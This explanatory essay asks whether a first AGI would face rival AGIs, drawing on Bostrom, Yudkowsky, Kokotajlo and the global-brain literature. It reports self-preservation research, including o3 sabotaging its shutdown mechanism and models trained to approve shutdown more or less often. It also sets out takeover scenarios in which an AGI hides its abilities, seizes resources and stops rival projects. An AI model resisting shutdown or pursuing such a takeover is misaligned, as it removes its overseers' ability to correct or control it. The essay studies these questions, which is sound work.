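# Would an AGI face competition from AGIs with different goals?

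## The question and the terms it needs

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Several companies are trying to build one, and much writing on AI safety considers what would happen if such a system had goals that harmed people. A common reply is that the harmful system would not be alone. If one maker can build an AGI, others probably can too, and their systems may have different goals. Informally, the question is whether those other AGIs would stop the harmful one.

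Informal writers often hope that an AGI would face competition from AGIs with different goals. The blog post *A Dark Forest of ASIs* compares competition among artificial superintelligences (ASIs) to mutually assured destruction between nuclear powers. Each system would expect the others to attack it if it tried to dominate the world, so it might hold back even if none of them cared about people. *AI Safety in the Presence of Multiple ASI Systems* (2025) reaches a similar idea from a gloomier scenario, in which a programmer removes the safety restrictions from a household robot and uses it to free other robots. Safe AGIs might then be people's only protection against unsafe ones.

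### Three questions in one

This question combines three others: will there be several AGIs, will several remain, and will their rivalry help people? The hope that rivalry will help people requires a yes to all three, but the answers depend on different facts. How many AGIs people build depends on money, computer chips and know-how, and on how closely the makers follow one another. Whether several remain depends on what the systems can do to each other, and on whether they would rather combine than compete. How their rivalry affects people depends on what the systems want and how they pursue it.

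Suppose that three companies each build an AGI in the same year, and a month later one AGI breaks into the other two companies' data centres and deletes its competitors, so that only one is left. Or suppose that all three survive and distrust one another for decades. People might then be safer, because each AGI has to take the others into account, or they might be harmed in conflicts between them.

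An AGI is aligned if its goals are compatible with human wellbeing and misaligned if they are not. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) mostly models a single AGI facing a single human authority, but it also sketches what could happen with more than one AGI. They might cooperate, perhaps against people, or compete. If two AGIs were misaligned, one might move against people first to get ahead of the other.

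In *The polarity problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein separate the number of AGIs from the question of safety. Their problem is to estimate how likely it is that one superintelligence alone will shape the future, given that at least one strategic, power-seeking AGI exists. They also tentatively judge that people would be safer with several AGIs. They write that readers who think the opposite can reverse each of the safety recommendations, which would leave the estimate unchanged.

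### The terms

A system could reasonably be called an AGI if it could draft a contract, find the fault in a program and plan a laboratory experiment, each about as well as a professional. A program that only plays chess would not qualify, however well it played. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the term more narrowly, for systems that also plan strategically, seek power and can improve themselves, so their conclusions do not necessarily apply to a capable system without those traits.

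A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any person in almost every field. It would outdo the best physicists, generals and advertisers at their own work.

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with one member, and used it for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

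A singleton under this definition doesn't have to be a machine. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart. Bostrom also allows for a moral code that spreads to everyone because its followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders. All of these arrangements can solve coordination problems on a world scale, such as ending an arms race. A singleton can also contain conflicting aims, just as a liberal state contains millions of people who want different things and is still one state. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form some kind of singleton, which is a much weaker prediction than that one AI will take over.

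A unipolar outcome is a future shaped by one dominant AI system, or by one group that controls it. If one company's AGI shut down every competing project and then ran the world's industry and armies, the outcome would be unipolar. A multipolar outcome is a future shaped by several powerful AI systems, none of which can dominate the rest. An example is five AGIs of similar strength that trade with one another, each with its own factories and data centres. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios*, a short reference entry, requires only that no single AI or agent takes over the world, so a world without any powerful AI would also count as multipolar.

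*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), a speculative essay on worlds with many AIs, distinguishes two multipolar outcomes, an oligopoly of a few AIs and a "fully diluted" world with an enormous population of them. Game theory can describe a few systems that watch and respond to one another's moves, but economics and the study of evolution offer better tools for describing an enormous population.

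The words singleton and unipolar are close in meaning, but they don't always apply to the same outcome. If five equally strong AGIs were bound by a treaty that none of them could break, the outcome would be multipolar because no single AI would dominate, but the five together might meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder take complete control of the world. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns against racing for one. How large the lead must be depends on what everyone else has. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that dominating the world may be harder than destroying it, since a ruler might have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones. According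 to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the holder of such a lead could use threats or military force to stop all other AI programmes.

An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps with almost any other aim. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) repeats an illustration from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A machine that competently pursues the task of fetching coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, whether or not anyone gave it a wish to survive. Resources and safety from rivals are instrumental goals in the same sense, so two AGIs could come into conflict even if neither cared what the other was trying to achieve.

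### When two AIs count as two

AGIs are harder to count than people, who each have one body and roughly one set of aims. A developer with one AGI will have strong reasons to make many copies of it to do more work, and to let the copies share what they learn. The result is a collective AGI, meaning many AIs that are each generally intelligent on their own and work together much as people do in a society.

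A collective differs from a single AGI with several internal modules because its members can have their own training and goals, whereas a developer trains the modules together for one objective. It also differs from a network of specialised services because any member could take on many different roles. For comparison, no individual human was clever enough to take control of the world from chimpanzees, but millions of people did it by pooling their knowledge over generations.

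Whether a collective is one party or many depends on how much its members agree. If their goals differ, the group may be less single-minded than one AGI of the same total ability. Competition among the members could also drive the group towards dangerous behaviour. For example, competition between companies makes humans more dangerous to chimpanzees, even though few companies have plans that involve chimpanzees.

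One objection to the idea of a collective is that no natural line separates one AI from several. Two AIs may be exact copies, or former copies that have since built up different memories. One may have been made by training the other further. They may share a design and training data but have started from different random numbers, or they may have nothing in common.

Two rough tests help with the cases in between. The first is whether two sets of computers would both keep working towards some end if every cable between them were cut. If so, there is a sense in which they were already two agents. The second is whether an observer would need game theory to describe them. For example, if one program picks its actions at random so that another cannot predict them, the two are at least partly opponents. The tests can give different answers, because two identical copies with one shared goal would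 be two agents by the first test, but there would be no contest between them for game theory to describe. The second test is the one that matters for rivalry, because rivalry requires a contest.

Arbel and colleagues reach a similar answer in law, where the problem is deciding which AI should bear the consequences of a harmful act. In their opening story, a household's AI agent makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection. The copies work with models from several other companies and end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. The household's agent and its copies could count as eighteen agents, as one, or as part of one larger agent that includes some of the other companies' models.

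Arbel and colleagues propose counting one agent for each coherent set of goals, and they illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if both twins are content as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's misdeeds to keep Betty free, and only a law that treats the pair as one agent can deter them. The test concerns behaviour and does not require an AI to be conscious of its goals.

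Counted this way, a million copies of one model with one goal may act as a single party, and two models with opposed goals are rivals even if they run on the same machines. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, counted similarly in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He said that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of one to three of their smartest AIs, the world would contain "basically 10 minds" with the power to decide almost everything.

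But identical copies do not always share a goal, because some goals refer to the agent that has them. A person who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend climbs it, and Arbel and colleagues suggest that an AI could want to be the one that helps its user. Two perfect copies that each wanted to be in charge would be rivals, even though the same words would describe both their goals.

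Ease of communication doesn't settle whether AGIs would compete either. The discussion under the forum post *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* includes the claim that AGIs from the same model would collaborate better than people do, because any copy can use a training update made for another and understand what another writes. One participant found this far from obvious, and largely irrelevant even where true. The doubt is reasonable, since people who speak the same language can still be enemies.

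Experiments offer some evidence on how language models treat their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite work by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 early trials. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt described the copy on that computer as the only one. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models' self-interest extends to their copies. The same prompt also included a warning that the model would never run again, which could explain the increase without any concern for copies.

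Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, described to five models a second deployment with the same parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model), context, goal and preferences, and asked each model whether that deployment was itself. Fewer than 1% of the answers were yes. Hao and Ho then trained versions of the models on short dialogues that defined what "I" refers to and expressed no wishes or values. When the dialogues defined "I" as the parameters, 70% of answers called the identical deployment "me". The figure was 80% for the goal, 83% for the preferences, and zero for one particular running process.

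The training also affected a choice that the dialogues never mentioned. Before training, the models approved 47% of proposals to shut them down and hand their work to an identical deployment. Approval rose to 95% among models that identified with their goal and fell to 11% among those that identified with a single running process. The models were answering multiple-choice questions about invented situations, and a model might well cooperate with a copy that it does not call "me". Still, the results suggest that identical software is not enough to make copies one party, and that fairly light training can make them more or less like one.

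### Four positions

Writers have defended four main positions. The first is that the first AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it to prevent any rival from arising. The second is that a system on the scale of the internet would have no rival, because nothing else of that scale would exist. The third, more hopeful, is that several AGIs with different goals would survive and check one another, which would give people some protection from each of them. The fourth is that several AGIs would prefer a deal to a fight and would then act as one, whether or not the deal included people.

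## The view that the first AGI would allow no rivals

People who hold this view usually accept that many makers could build an AGI, and they think this is why the first one would act to stop rivals. In their scenario, one AGI appears before the others and improves itself faster than any follower can. It concludes that later AGIs, which would have different goals and could also improve themselves, are the main threat to its own goals. It then prevents anyone from building them while its lead still makes this easy. Competition among AGIs would therefore never begin, or would end almost at once.

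The first AGI would prevent rivals only if it had both the ability and a reason to do so. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, made the best-known case that it would have both.

### Bostrom's path to a decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom begins with how quickly an AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, a transition he calls the takeoff. He writes its speed as a ratio:

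rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. A thousand good engineers will make quick progress only if the next improvements are easy to find.

At first, people do nearly all the work of improving the system. Bostrom calls the point where the system begins to contribute more to its own improvement than its makers and the rest of the world combined the crossover. After that, each gain in ability also adds to the effort behind the next gain. If recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system further, stays constant, ability grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls, ability grows even faster. In one of Bostrom's examples, outside effort doubles a system's ability every 18 months until the crossover. With the system's own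 effort added, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and ability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. These figures are only illustrations, since nobody knows how recalcitrance would change around the human level.

How many projects reach superintelligence together depends on how long a takeoff lasts compared with the time gap between projects. Bostrom estimated typical gaps from six technologies in the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, including the fission bomb and the first satellites. The slower country followed the faster one by between one month and 60 months. A takeoff that lasted hours, days or weeks would therefore probably end before a second project began its own takeoff. If it lasted decades, several projects could go through takeoff at the same time. A takeoff of intermediate length could have either result.

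One project can end up far ahead even if two takeoffs overlap. Suppose a system needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to become strongly superintelligent, and that the second project starts six months after the first. At the end of the year, the leader is superintelligent, while the follower is still three months short of the crossover and depends mostly on human engineers. Bostrom compares them to two cyclists on a hill, whose gap widens when the first one passes the top and speeds downhill.

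Imitation normally narrows a leader's advantage, but Bostrom expected an AI to leak fewer secrets than a company does. Rivals can hire or bribe a company's employees because employees have their own interests, which the parts of an AI may lack. A leader far enough ahead might also use methods that followers could not adopt without rebuilding their systems.

Bostrom did not claim that any of this was certain. According to Brundage's summary of the book in *Superintelligence review*, Bostrom thinks a slow takeoff is possible but a fast or moderate one deserves serious attention.

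### Yudkowsky's argument from self-improvement

Yudkowsky expected a larger jump from a smaller initial lead. He explained why in *Hard Takeoff* (2008), a blog post from his debate with the economist Robin Hanson (the debate was later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). Hanson expected progress to come from a whole economy of AIs that traded improvements.

Technology has improved greatly over the past few centuries, while the human brains that produce it have stayed much the same. An AI that rewrote its own methods would improve its ability to make further improvements. Yudkowsky compares this to reinvesting the interest on a bond, which makes the total return grow exponentially (dy/dt = my) rather than linearly (y = mt).

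He concluded that a self-improving AI would probably either stall, because each improvement made fewer further improvements possible, or accelerate far beyond people's ability to respond, which he called going "FOOM". Progress at a pace people could follow would require diminishing returns of just the right strength, and he saw no reason to expect them.

One reader correctly objected that m can take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish fast takeoffs from slow ones. Yudkowsky's argument depends more on the sudden jumps he describes. For example, an AI running on a thousand processors might calculate that its planned improvements would take fifty years. It could then break into badly defended computers across the internet, or rent more, and apply every later improvement to far more hardware. Yudkowsky compared this to adding uranium to a pile, where the physics stays the same but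 the chain reaction sustains itself above a certain size. He expected another jump when an AI became able to do AI research as well as human researchers. He thought such jumps made it impossible to calculate the course of a takeoff.

An AI that improved itself quickly would still have rivals if the AIs behind it improved just as fast. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argued that whether one AI pulls ahead depends largely on whether improvements spread to the others. Knowledge crosses borders, so poorer countries can catch up. China's economy, for example, was growing at about 8% a year while Australia's grew at 3%. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees, by contrast, exchanged practically no genes after they separated, so chimpanzees gained nothing from changes in the human brain and fell further behind.

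In the scenario he thought more likely, AIs differ so much in design that an improvement to one does little for another, and the leading projects keep their research secret. One AI finds a key algorithm first and improves quickly, with an especially large jump near the end, perhaps when it learns to design molecular machines. A competitor that started seven days behind would end up with far less advanced technology, and the leader could shut it down or limit its growth.

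Yudkowsky also considered an extreme case that even he found implausible, where a trick produces a superintelligence five seconds after someone discovers it. A second project would be unlikely to find the same trick in that time. The discoverer would also have no reason to sell it, even for a billion dollars, because keeping it secret for five seconds would be worth far more. An AI might therefore trade its ordinary discoveries but keep the most powerful ones to itself.

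Hanson did partly change Yudkowsky's mind. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their makers shared algorithms, and successful AI designs might drive out the others until most AIs were similar enough to exchange improvements. Yudkowsky came to see a world of many AIs as "not completely unthinkable". The leading systems are now large neural networks of broadly similar design, which fits Hanson's expectation better, although their makers keep much of their research private.

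The speed and concentration of power also depend on what has to improve. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* compares self-improvement through software alone with self-improvement that also needs better chips or a larger industrial base. The software version would concentrate power most, in the hands of whoever owned the AI chips and algorithms. If progress also required better chips, the countries that make them, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, would share that power. Yudkowsky's scenario is therefore most plausible if software can keep improving for a long time without new factories.

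### Why the first AGI would want to prevent rivals

An AGI whose only aim is to calculate more digits of pi could still have to compete for electricity and metals with a later AGI that wants to make as many cars as possible. Unlike people, the later AGI might become as capable as the first, or more so. Stopping it might be easy before anyone had built it but impossible a year afterwards. The same reasoning would apply if the car-making AGI came first. Preventing rivals is thus an instrumental goal for either AGI, even if it has no wish to rule.

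If the first AGI lived alongside others, it would also have to keep guarding against every one of them, including any that people built later, and a single defeat could end its plans for good. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* adds that one AGI with an incentive to seize power could destabilise a whole group, because its attack might force the others to react. An AGI that was willing to coexist might then attack first because it expected another to do so.

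An AGI that cared only about people would also have a reason to prevent rivals. Another developer might build a misaligned AGI, and preventing that might be the surest way to keep people safe. According to pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Yudkowsky coined the term "pivotal act" for using an aligned AI to halt all competing projects. Kokotajlo has suggested a milder version, in which people with an aligned AI help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects. Such an AI would still prevent competition from other AGIs, but it could leave most of human life alone and interfere only with the computers of dangerous projects.

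The motive to prevent rivals could also come from an AGI's owners. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* warns that the first developer could make its dominance permanent, and that any group in control of a superintelligence could escape political checks. Such a group could order its AGI to prevent rivals even if the AGI had no ambitions of its own.

The American nuclear monopoly is a reason to doubt the motive. For four years after 1945 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it did not use them to stop others from building their own. Some prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, wanted it to attack the Soviet Union or threaten to. In 1946 the American government instead offered to give up its monopoly and place nuclear technology under an international agency, but Stalin refused.

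Bostrom replied that the things that restrain people might not restrain an AI. Most people would refuse to bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, because they value the second fortune less than the first. An AI that valued every additional unit of something equally would accept the bet at any odds better than even. People also follow rules against certain acts whatever the benefits, but an AI might not. A unified AI has no factions, so it wouldn't have to worry, as human conspirators do, that a smaller faction will later push it out. A nuclear war would have been catastrophic even for the side that won, but a large enough lead in technology might let an AI disarm everyone without killing anybody.

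Wu (2022) argues in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* that several competing AIs are a real possibility, but accepts that the inhibitions that restrain humans would restrain AIs less well. Wu objects that wanting power is different from wanting to control the world. An AI with several objectives would have many things to weigh, and its best choice overall might not lead to world domination.

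A defender of the first position can reply that stopping rivals takes much less than ruling the world, since the AGI only has to control who builds other AGIs. This reply works well for open-ended goals, but not for small, short-lived ones. An AGI whose only goal is to translate a book by Friday has little reason to stop an AGI that would appear next year.

Some AGIs might value the existence of other minds. An AGI that valued powerful and independent minds would be an exception, but one that only wanted as many minds as possible could create many weak minds and still prevent any strong rival.

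### Kokotajlo on slow takeoff

Bostrom thought a slow takeoff would probably leave several projects close together. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo argued that one project could pull ahead even then. He assumed that AI progress would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects trading and stealing technology. He still saw at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would become able to take over the world.

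Kokotajlo based this on military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived. He admitted he was no historian, but believed that several times in the past 300 years one country could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. He compared such gaps to chess ratings, in which a player who is 400 points ahead wins about 90% of the time, and put the Germany of 1939 roughly 400 points above the whole world of about 1910. If a 30-year lead was enough at that pace of progress, a lead of four months to three years should be enough when progress is 10 to 100 times faster.

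Leads of that length are common in technology. Kokotajlo thought that the leader could keep its lead by using everyone else's published discoveries while hiding its own. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb. England failed to keep its early industrial technology within its borders, but a single company has far fewer secrets to protect than a national economy and would need to protect them for less time.

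The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that a project that hoarded its discoveries would lose access to other projects' private discoveries and to the equipment it needed, and so would fall behind projects that traded. Kokotajlo suggested that a government could avoid this problem by taxing the AI economy and spending the money on a secret project.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo withdrew his main argument after finding an error in it. He had confused two measures of a lead, the number of secret ideas and the time followers need to catch up. If followers find ten ideas a year and the leader has 30 secret ones, the lead is three years. If everyone then works ten times faster, the followers can find those 30 ideas in less than four months, and the leader needs 300 secret ideas to be three years ahead.

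Whether the leader can build up such a store depends on where its progress comes from. If each project relies only on its own discoveries, the leader's store grows fast enough. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them increases, but they remain three seconds apart. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance still increases slightly, but the gap in time shrinks dramatically.

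Kokotajlo still believed that faster progress shortens the lead needed for a decisive advantage. He thought that a company which did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get one. It could gain control of the government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism, without having to defeat it in a war. He also expected spying and leaks to speed up less than AI research, but was unsure whether this would make up for the shrinking lead. The corrected argument therefore applies mainly to a leader that makes a large share of the world's progress itself, and gives little reason to expect a takeover by one company among many similar ones.

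### The disputed premises

The complete argument depends on five premises:

1. Speed: the first AGI improves fast enough to turn a head start into an overwhelming lead before others catch up.
2. Secrecy: others cannot steal, copy or independently rediscover its advances in that time.
3. Physical power: the AGI can turn its intelligence into the means to stop other projects in the real world.
4. Motive: later AGIs would threaten its goals.
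5. Willingness to strike under uncertainty: it acts even though it cannot be sure of success.

The fourth premise is the least disputed, at least for an AGI with open-ended goals. Critics contest the other four.

Wu points out that the leader might reach a bottleneck while its followers were still making easy progress, so the gap could close. Wu also doubts that any fixed level of ability guarantees dominance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also questions the assumption that an AI at some level of ability would give its owner a decisive advantage over someone whose AI was only one level behind.

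It seems doubtful that an AGI project could keep its work secret today. *Against racing to AGI* argues that current cybersecurity cannot stop a state from stealing a model, and a skilled thief could then catch up without repeating the research. Bostrom's point about perfectly loyal parts doesn't help much, because people would still run the project in its early stages and could leak its secrets. Wu adds that other teams could reach the same breakthrough from shared scientific knowledge without stealing anything. Governments could also choose to reduce secrecy. Kokotajlo, who now heads the AI Futures Project, discussed one such plan, "AI 2040", on a Lawfare podcast. Under this plan, the United States and China are highly open with each other about AI research to delay superintelligence.

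The premise about physical power is harder to test. Bostrom imagined an AGI that hid its abilities, earned or stole money, took over robots and automated laboratories, and paid or persuaded people to do the rest. Wu replies that turning discoveries into power takes time. Chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb did not explode until 1945, and even then the United States did not control the world. Rivals could use such a delay to prepare a defence, which usually takes less time than preparing to dominate everyone.

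An AGI also depends on data centres that people can attack. According to *Against racing to AGI*, states that fear subjugation would consider sabotage and bombing, either of which could stop work at a data centre almost immediately. Bostrom answers the problem of delay by arguing that a superintelligence would greatly speed up manufacturing and the development of new technology. According to an article in Lawfare, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, leaves open whether an AI takeover would succeed.

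Willingness to strike matters because the AGI might not know whether it could win, or even how many rivals it had, since some might be developing in secret, as Wu notes. A failed attack would reveal the AGI's intentions and give everyone else a reason to unite against it, but waiting would give rivals time to grow stronger. An AGI that expected to stay ahead could prepare until it was nearly certain of success, while one that expected to lose its lead soon would have to act on worse odds or not at all. Bostrom's AI that values every additional unit equally might take that risk, but an AGI that already had most of what it wanted would have much less to gain from it.

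## The argument that the internet has no rival

According to another argument, a large enough AGI would have no rivals, not even potential ones it would need to stop. The usual comparison is with the internet. Billions of people use it, and nobody is building a second one to take its users. If an AGI reached that scale, asking which other AGIs compete with it might make as little sense as asking the same question about the internet.

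The comparison usually comes up informally, so the version below is a reconstruction:

1. The internet is the largest information system in the world, and nothing competes with it.
2. An AGI would either grow out of the internet or absorb it.
3. Such an AGI would therefore have no rival of comparable size.
4. So it would not have to compete with AGIs that had different goals.

The closest published argument to this comes from research on the global brain, the idea that people and computers connected by the internet form one planet-wide intelligence.

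### The global brain

Francis Heylighen, a Belgian researcher in cybernetics (the study of how systems regulate themselves), explained the idea to general readers in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ* (2000). He wrote that people and computers together solve problems and discover ideas much as neurons do in a brain, with nobody in charge. He and a colleague had devised a way for the web to learn. If a reader opened two pages in quick succession, the link between them would grow stronger, and links that few people used would eventually disappear.

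The idea is older than the internet. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Heylighen traces it to three traditions. Organicism treats society or the planet as a living thing, encyclopedism aims for a universal network of knowledge, and emergentism expects a higher level of mind to evolve.

In Principia Cybernetica Web's FAQ, Heylighen considered whether the global brain could split into rivals. He thought it conceivable that groups of countries would each build their own intelligent network and exchange little with the others, as the capitalist and communist blocs did to some degree during the Cold War. But he thought two blocs were unlikely to stay level even if they began at about the same size. Technology grows exponentially, so a small difference in speed would become a widening gap, until everyone could see which bloc was doing better. The weaker bloc would then have to open up to the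 stronger one to learn from its success. He added that the growing exchange of goods and ideas made strict separation harder to maintain, and concluded that a lasting split was very unlikely.

This supports only part of the reconstruction, because Heylighen was not describing an AGI. His global brain has no goals apart from those of the people in it. He compared it to a market, which supplies whatever the public demands, and noted that the global brain would cease to exist if people stopped using it. He also dismissed the fear that AI would replace people, arguing that anything combined with a human brain will always be greater than that thing alone. That rule has already failed in chess, where a human partner now adds little or nothing to the best programs.

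In *Return to Eden*, Heylighen (2013) argued that superhuman intelligence would be spread across all people and their machines rather than concentrated in a single AI. Within a few decades, he argued, it would have all the knowledge needed to solve human problems, supply almost any product at negligible cost, and aim at the greatest happiness of the greatest number. He listed four main dangers, none of which was a rival global brain: chains of failures in tightly connected systems, ideas that make people lose touch with reality, the loss of human abilities through passive living, and a backlash against rapid change.

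Tyler's *The Second Superintelligence* comes closer to a claim about AGI. He expects the first superintelligence to spread everywhere and take the business of any would-be competitor. He thinks that if a company built it, the company would sell it to a government, or the system would become powerful enough to control the government. Tyler accepts that many separate companies exist today. He credits this partly to competition law, which limits mergers and bans price-fixing, but which regulators have never had to enforce against a superintelligence.

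Tyler also thinks competitors would struggle to copy the system. Its programs would run on the owner's servers, where competitors could not read them, and the owner would keep its methods secret rather than patent them, because a patent would publish them. He thinks two superintelligences are unlikely to exist at once, and the prospect worries him because they would probably have incompatible goals and each would try to eclipse the other. If academics or an open-source project released the technology, many superintelligences might compete for a long time before one pulled ahead.

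Heylighen and Tyler rely on three independent claims: people gain more by joining a large network than by staying out, small differences in growth become large gaps, and natural selection can't act on a system that fills the whole world because it has no competitors.

### Why joining beats staying out

A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The only telephone in the world would be useless. A network of n telephone users has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 1,000 users make 499,500 pairs and 2,000 users make 1,999,000. If those 2,000 people were split equally between two unconnected networks, they would lose about half of the possible pairs. People on a small network therefore have a reason to move to a larger one, and everyone who moves strengthens that reason for those who remain.

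Principia Cybernetica Web's FAQ extends this to countries, arguing that those that joined the global brain would gain such an advantage that the others would have to imitate them or fall behind. Heylighen saw no reason to force anyone to join, and compared those who stayed out to hermits or people who refuse to own a telephone.

But two networks can connect without merging. Gmail users can email Outlook users even though Google and Microsoft are competitors. Each company's customers get most of the benefit of one large network, and both companies stay independent.

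Joining a network also doesn't require a common goal. Heylighen compares the internet's technical standards to traffic rules. Everyone in a country has to drive on the same side of the road but can still drive wherever they like. The car-making AGI and the pi-calculating AGI could likewise share a network. Sharing it might even intensify their rivalry by making it easier for each to buy up electricity.

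### How small differences in growth become large gaps

Suppose that two AGIs start at the same level. One doubles its ability every 6 months and the other every 7 months. After 42 months, the faster AGI has doubled seven times and the slower one six times, so they have reached 128 and 64 times their starting level. The gap is twofold, and after 84 months it is fourfold. In general, after t months:

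gap = 2^(t/6 − t/7) = 2^(t/42)

Heylighen is therefore right that small differences grow, but they can take a long time to matter. A tenfold gap between these two AGIs would take almost 12 years to develop. Gaps between ordinary economies grow even more slowly. If two equal-sized blocs grew by 3% and 2% a year, the faster one would be only about 1.55 times as large as the other after 45 years, roughly the length of the Cold War.

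The calculation also assumes that the slower AGI learns nothing from the faster one. If the slower AGI instead copies every advance three months after the leader makes it, and the leader still doubles every six months, the leader stays ahead by a constant factor of 2^(3/6), or about 1.41.

Heylighen's own account of the Cold War includes this kind of copying, since he expected the weaker bloc to open up and adopt what had worked elsewhere. Copying would narrow the gap between the blocs but would not necessarily unite them. China opened its economy to foreign trade and technology from the late 1970s and became a much stronger competitor to the United States while keeping its own government and aims. An AGI could similarly copy a rival's methods and use them for its own goals.

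But self-improving AI might not grow at a steady exponential rate. If a system's percentage growth rate rises in proportion to its ability, a leader that starts 10% ahead will be 11 times as capable as the follower by the time the follower has grown tenfold. Even a follower that always copied the leader's advances three months later would fall further behind in relative terms, because the leader would grow by a larger percentage in each successive three-month period.

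So the growth argument works if followers cannot copy the leader or if growth accelerates sharply. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's case depends on these same premises about secrecy and speed, and the size of the internet supports neither.

### A system with nothing to compete against

Natural selection requires a population in which individuals differ and the traits of those that leave more offspring become more common. A system that filled the whole world would have no such population. Tyler imagines a single organism that never reproduces, is effectively immortal, and consciously decides how it will change.

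Heylighen (2007) describes human society in similar terms in *The Global Superorganism*. He defines a living system as one that produces its own components, which a society can do without reproducing. He counts only global society as a complete living system, because countries and companies still depend on outsiders for some of their people, goods or knowledge. His closest historical example of offspring is Britain's colonies in North America and Australia, which inherited its language, customs and technology and later became independent. He suggests that today's global society could have offspring only on other planets.

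A defender of the internet argument could add that animals fear rivals and fight over territory because natural selection favoured ancestors that did. A world-sized AGI with no such ancestry might lack these drives, but it could still want to prevent rivals as an instrumental goal.

Selection could also continue inside the system. Companies already make more copies of the AI models that attract customers and retire the ones that don't, so traits that help a model attract customers can spread even if all the models use one network. Rivals could also arise inside the system. Heylighen compares the police to an immune system, which has to deal with cancer cells as well as invaders. Cancer cells begin as part of the body and then stop responding to its controls, and some of a world-sized AGI's own copies or components might do the same. Tyler considers the related risk that competitors would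 take the code from robots the system had built, but he thinks the robots would be too limited, and their code too well disguised, for this to matter.

The evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson raises a different problem in *Glimpsing the Global Brain* (Heylighen and Wilson, 2021). Wilson thinks a whole system cannot come to work well unless it has competed with other whole systems, and Heylighen disagrees. The parts of a system can each pursue a successful strategy while the whole functions badly. Wilson's examples are primate groups in which a few bullies dominate everyone else, and ecosystems that are stable but don't work well for the species in them.

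Heylighen replied that parts can adjust to their neighbours until the whole is coordinated, as buyers and sellers do in a market. He added that a system can survive replacing a failed arrangement, as Belgium survives a change of government. Wilson answered that most business innovation comes from new companies that replace failed ones. They did not settle the matter, although Heylighen accepted that coordination from below often needs some direction from above.

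If Wilson is right, a planet-wide system that never had to compete with another might be a poorly coordinated collection of parts with conflicting aims. Competition among those parts could be severe.

### How the internet beat its rivals

The internet once had competitors, and Heylighen's FAQ mentions two in passing, Minitel and CompuServe. Minitel was a French network that the state telephone service introduced in the early 1980s. People used terminals at home to look up telephone numbers, book train tickets and send messages, and the service lasted until 2012. CompuServe was an American company that sold email, news and discussion forums over telephone lines.

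The internet had a more direct rival in Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a set of rules for communication between computers. International standards bodies developed OSI in the late 1970s and the 1980s, and many governments preferred it to TCP/IP, the rules the internet uses. From 1990 the United States required federal agencies to buy equipment that supported OSI. But TCP/IP was already working on many networks, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995.

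This history partly supports the argument, because one standard did win and people had good reason to join the network everyone else was joining. But the internet won mainly by connecting separate networks, whose owners could go on competing. CompuServe, for example, gave its customers internet access and became one provider among many.

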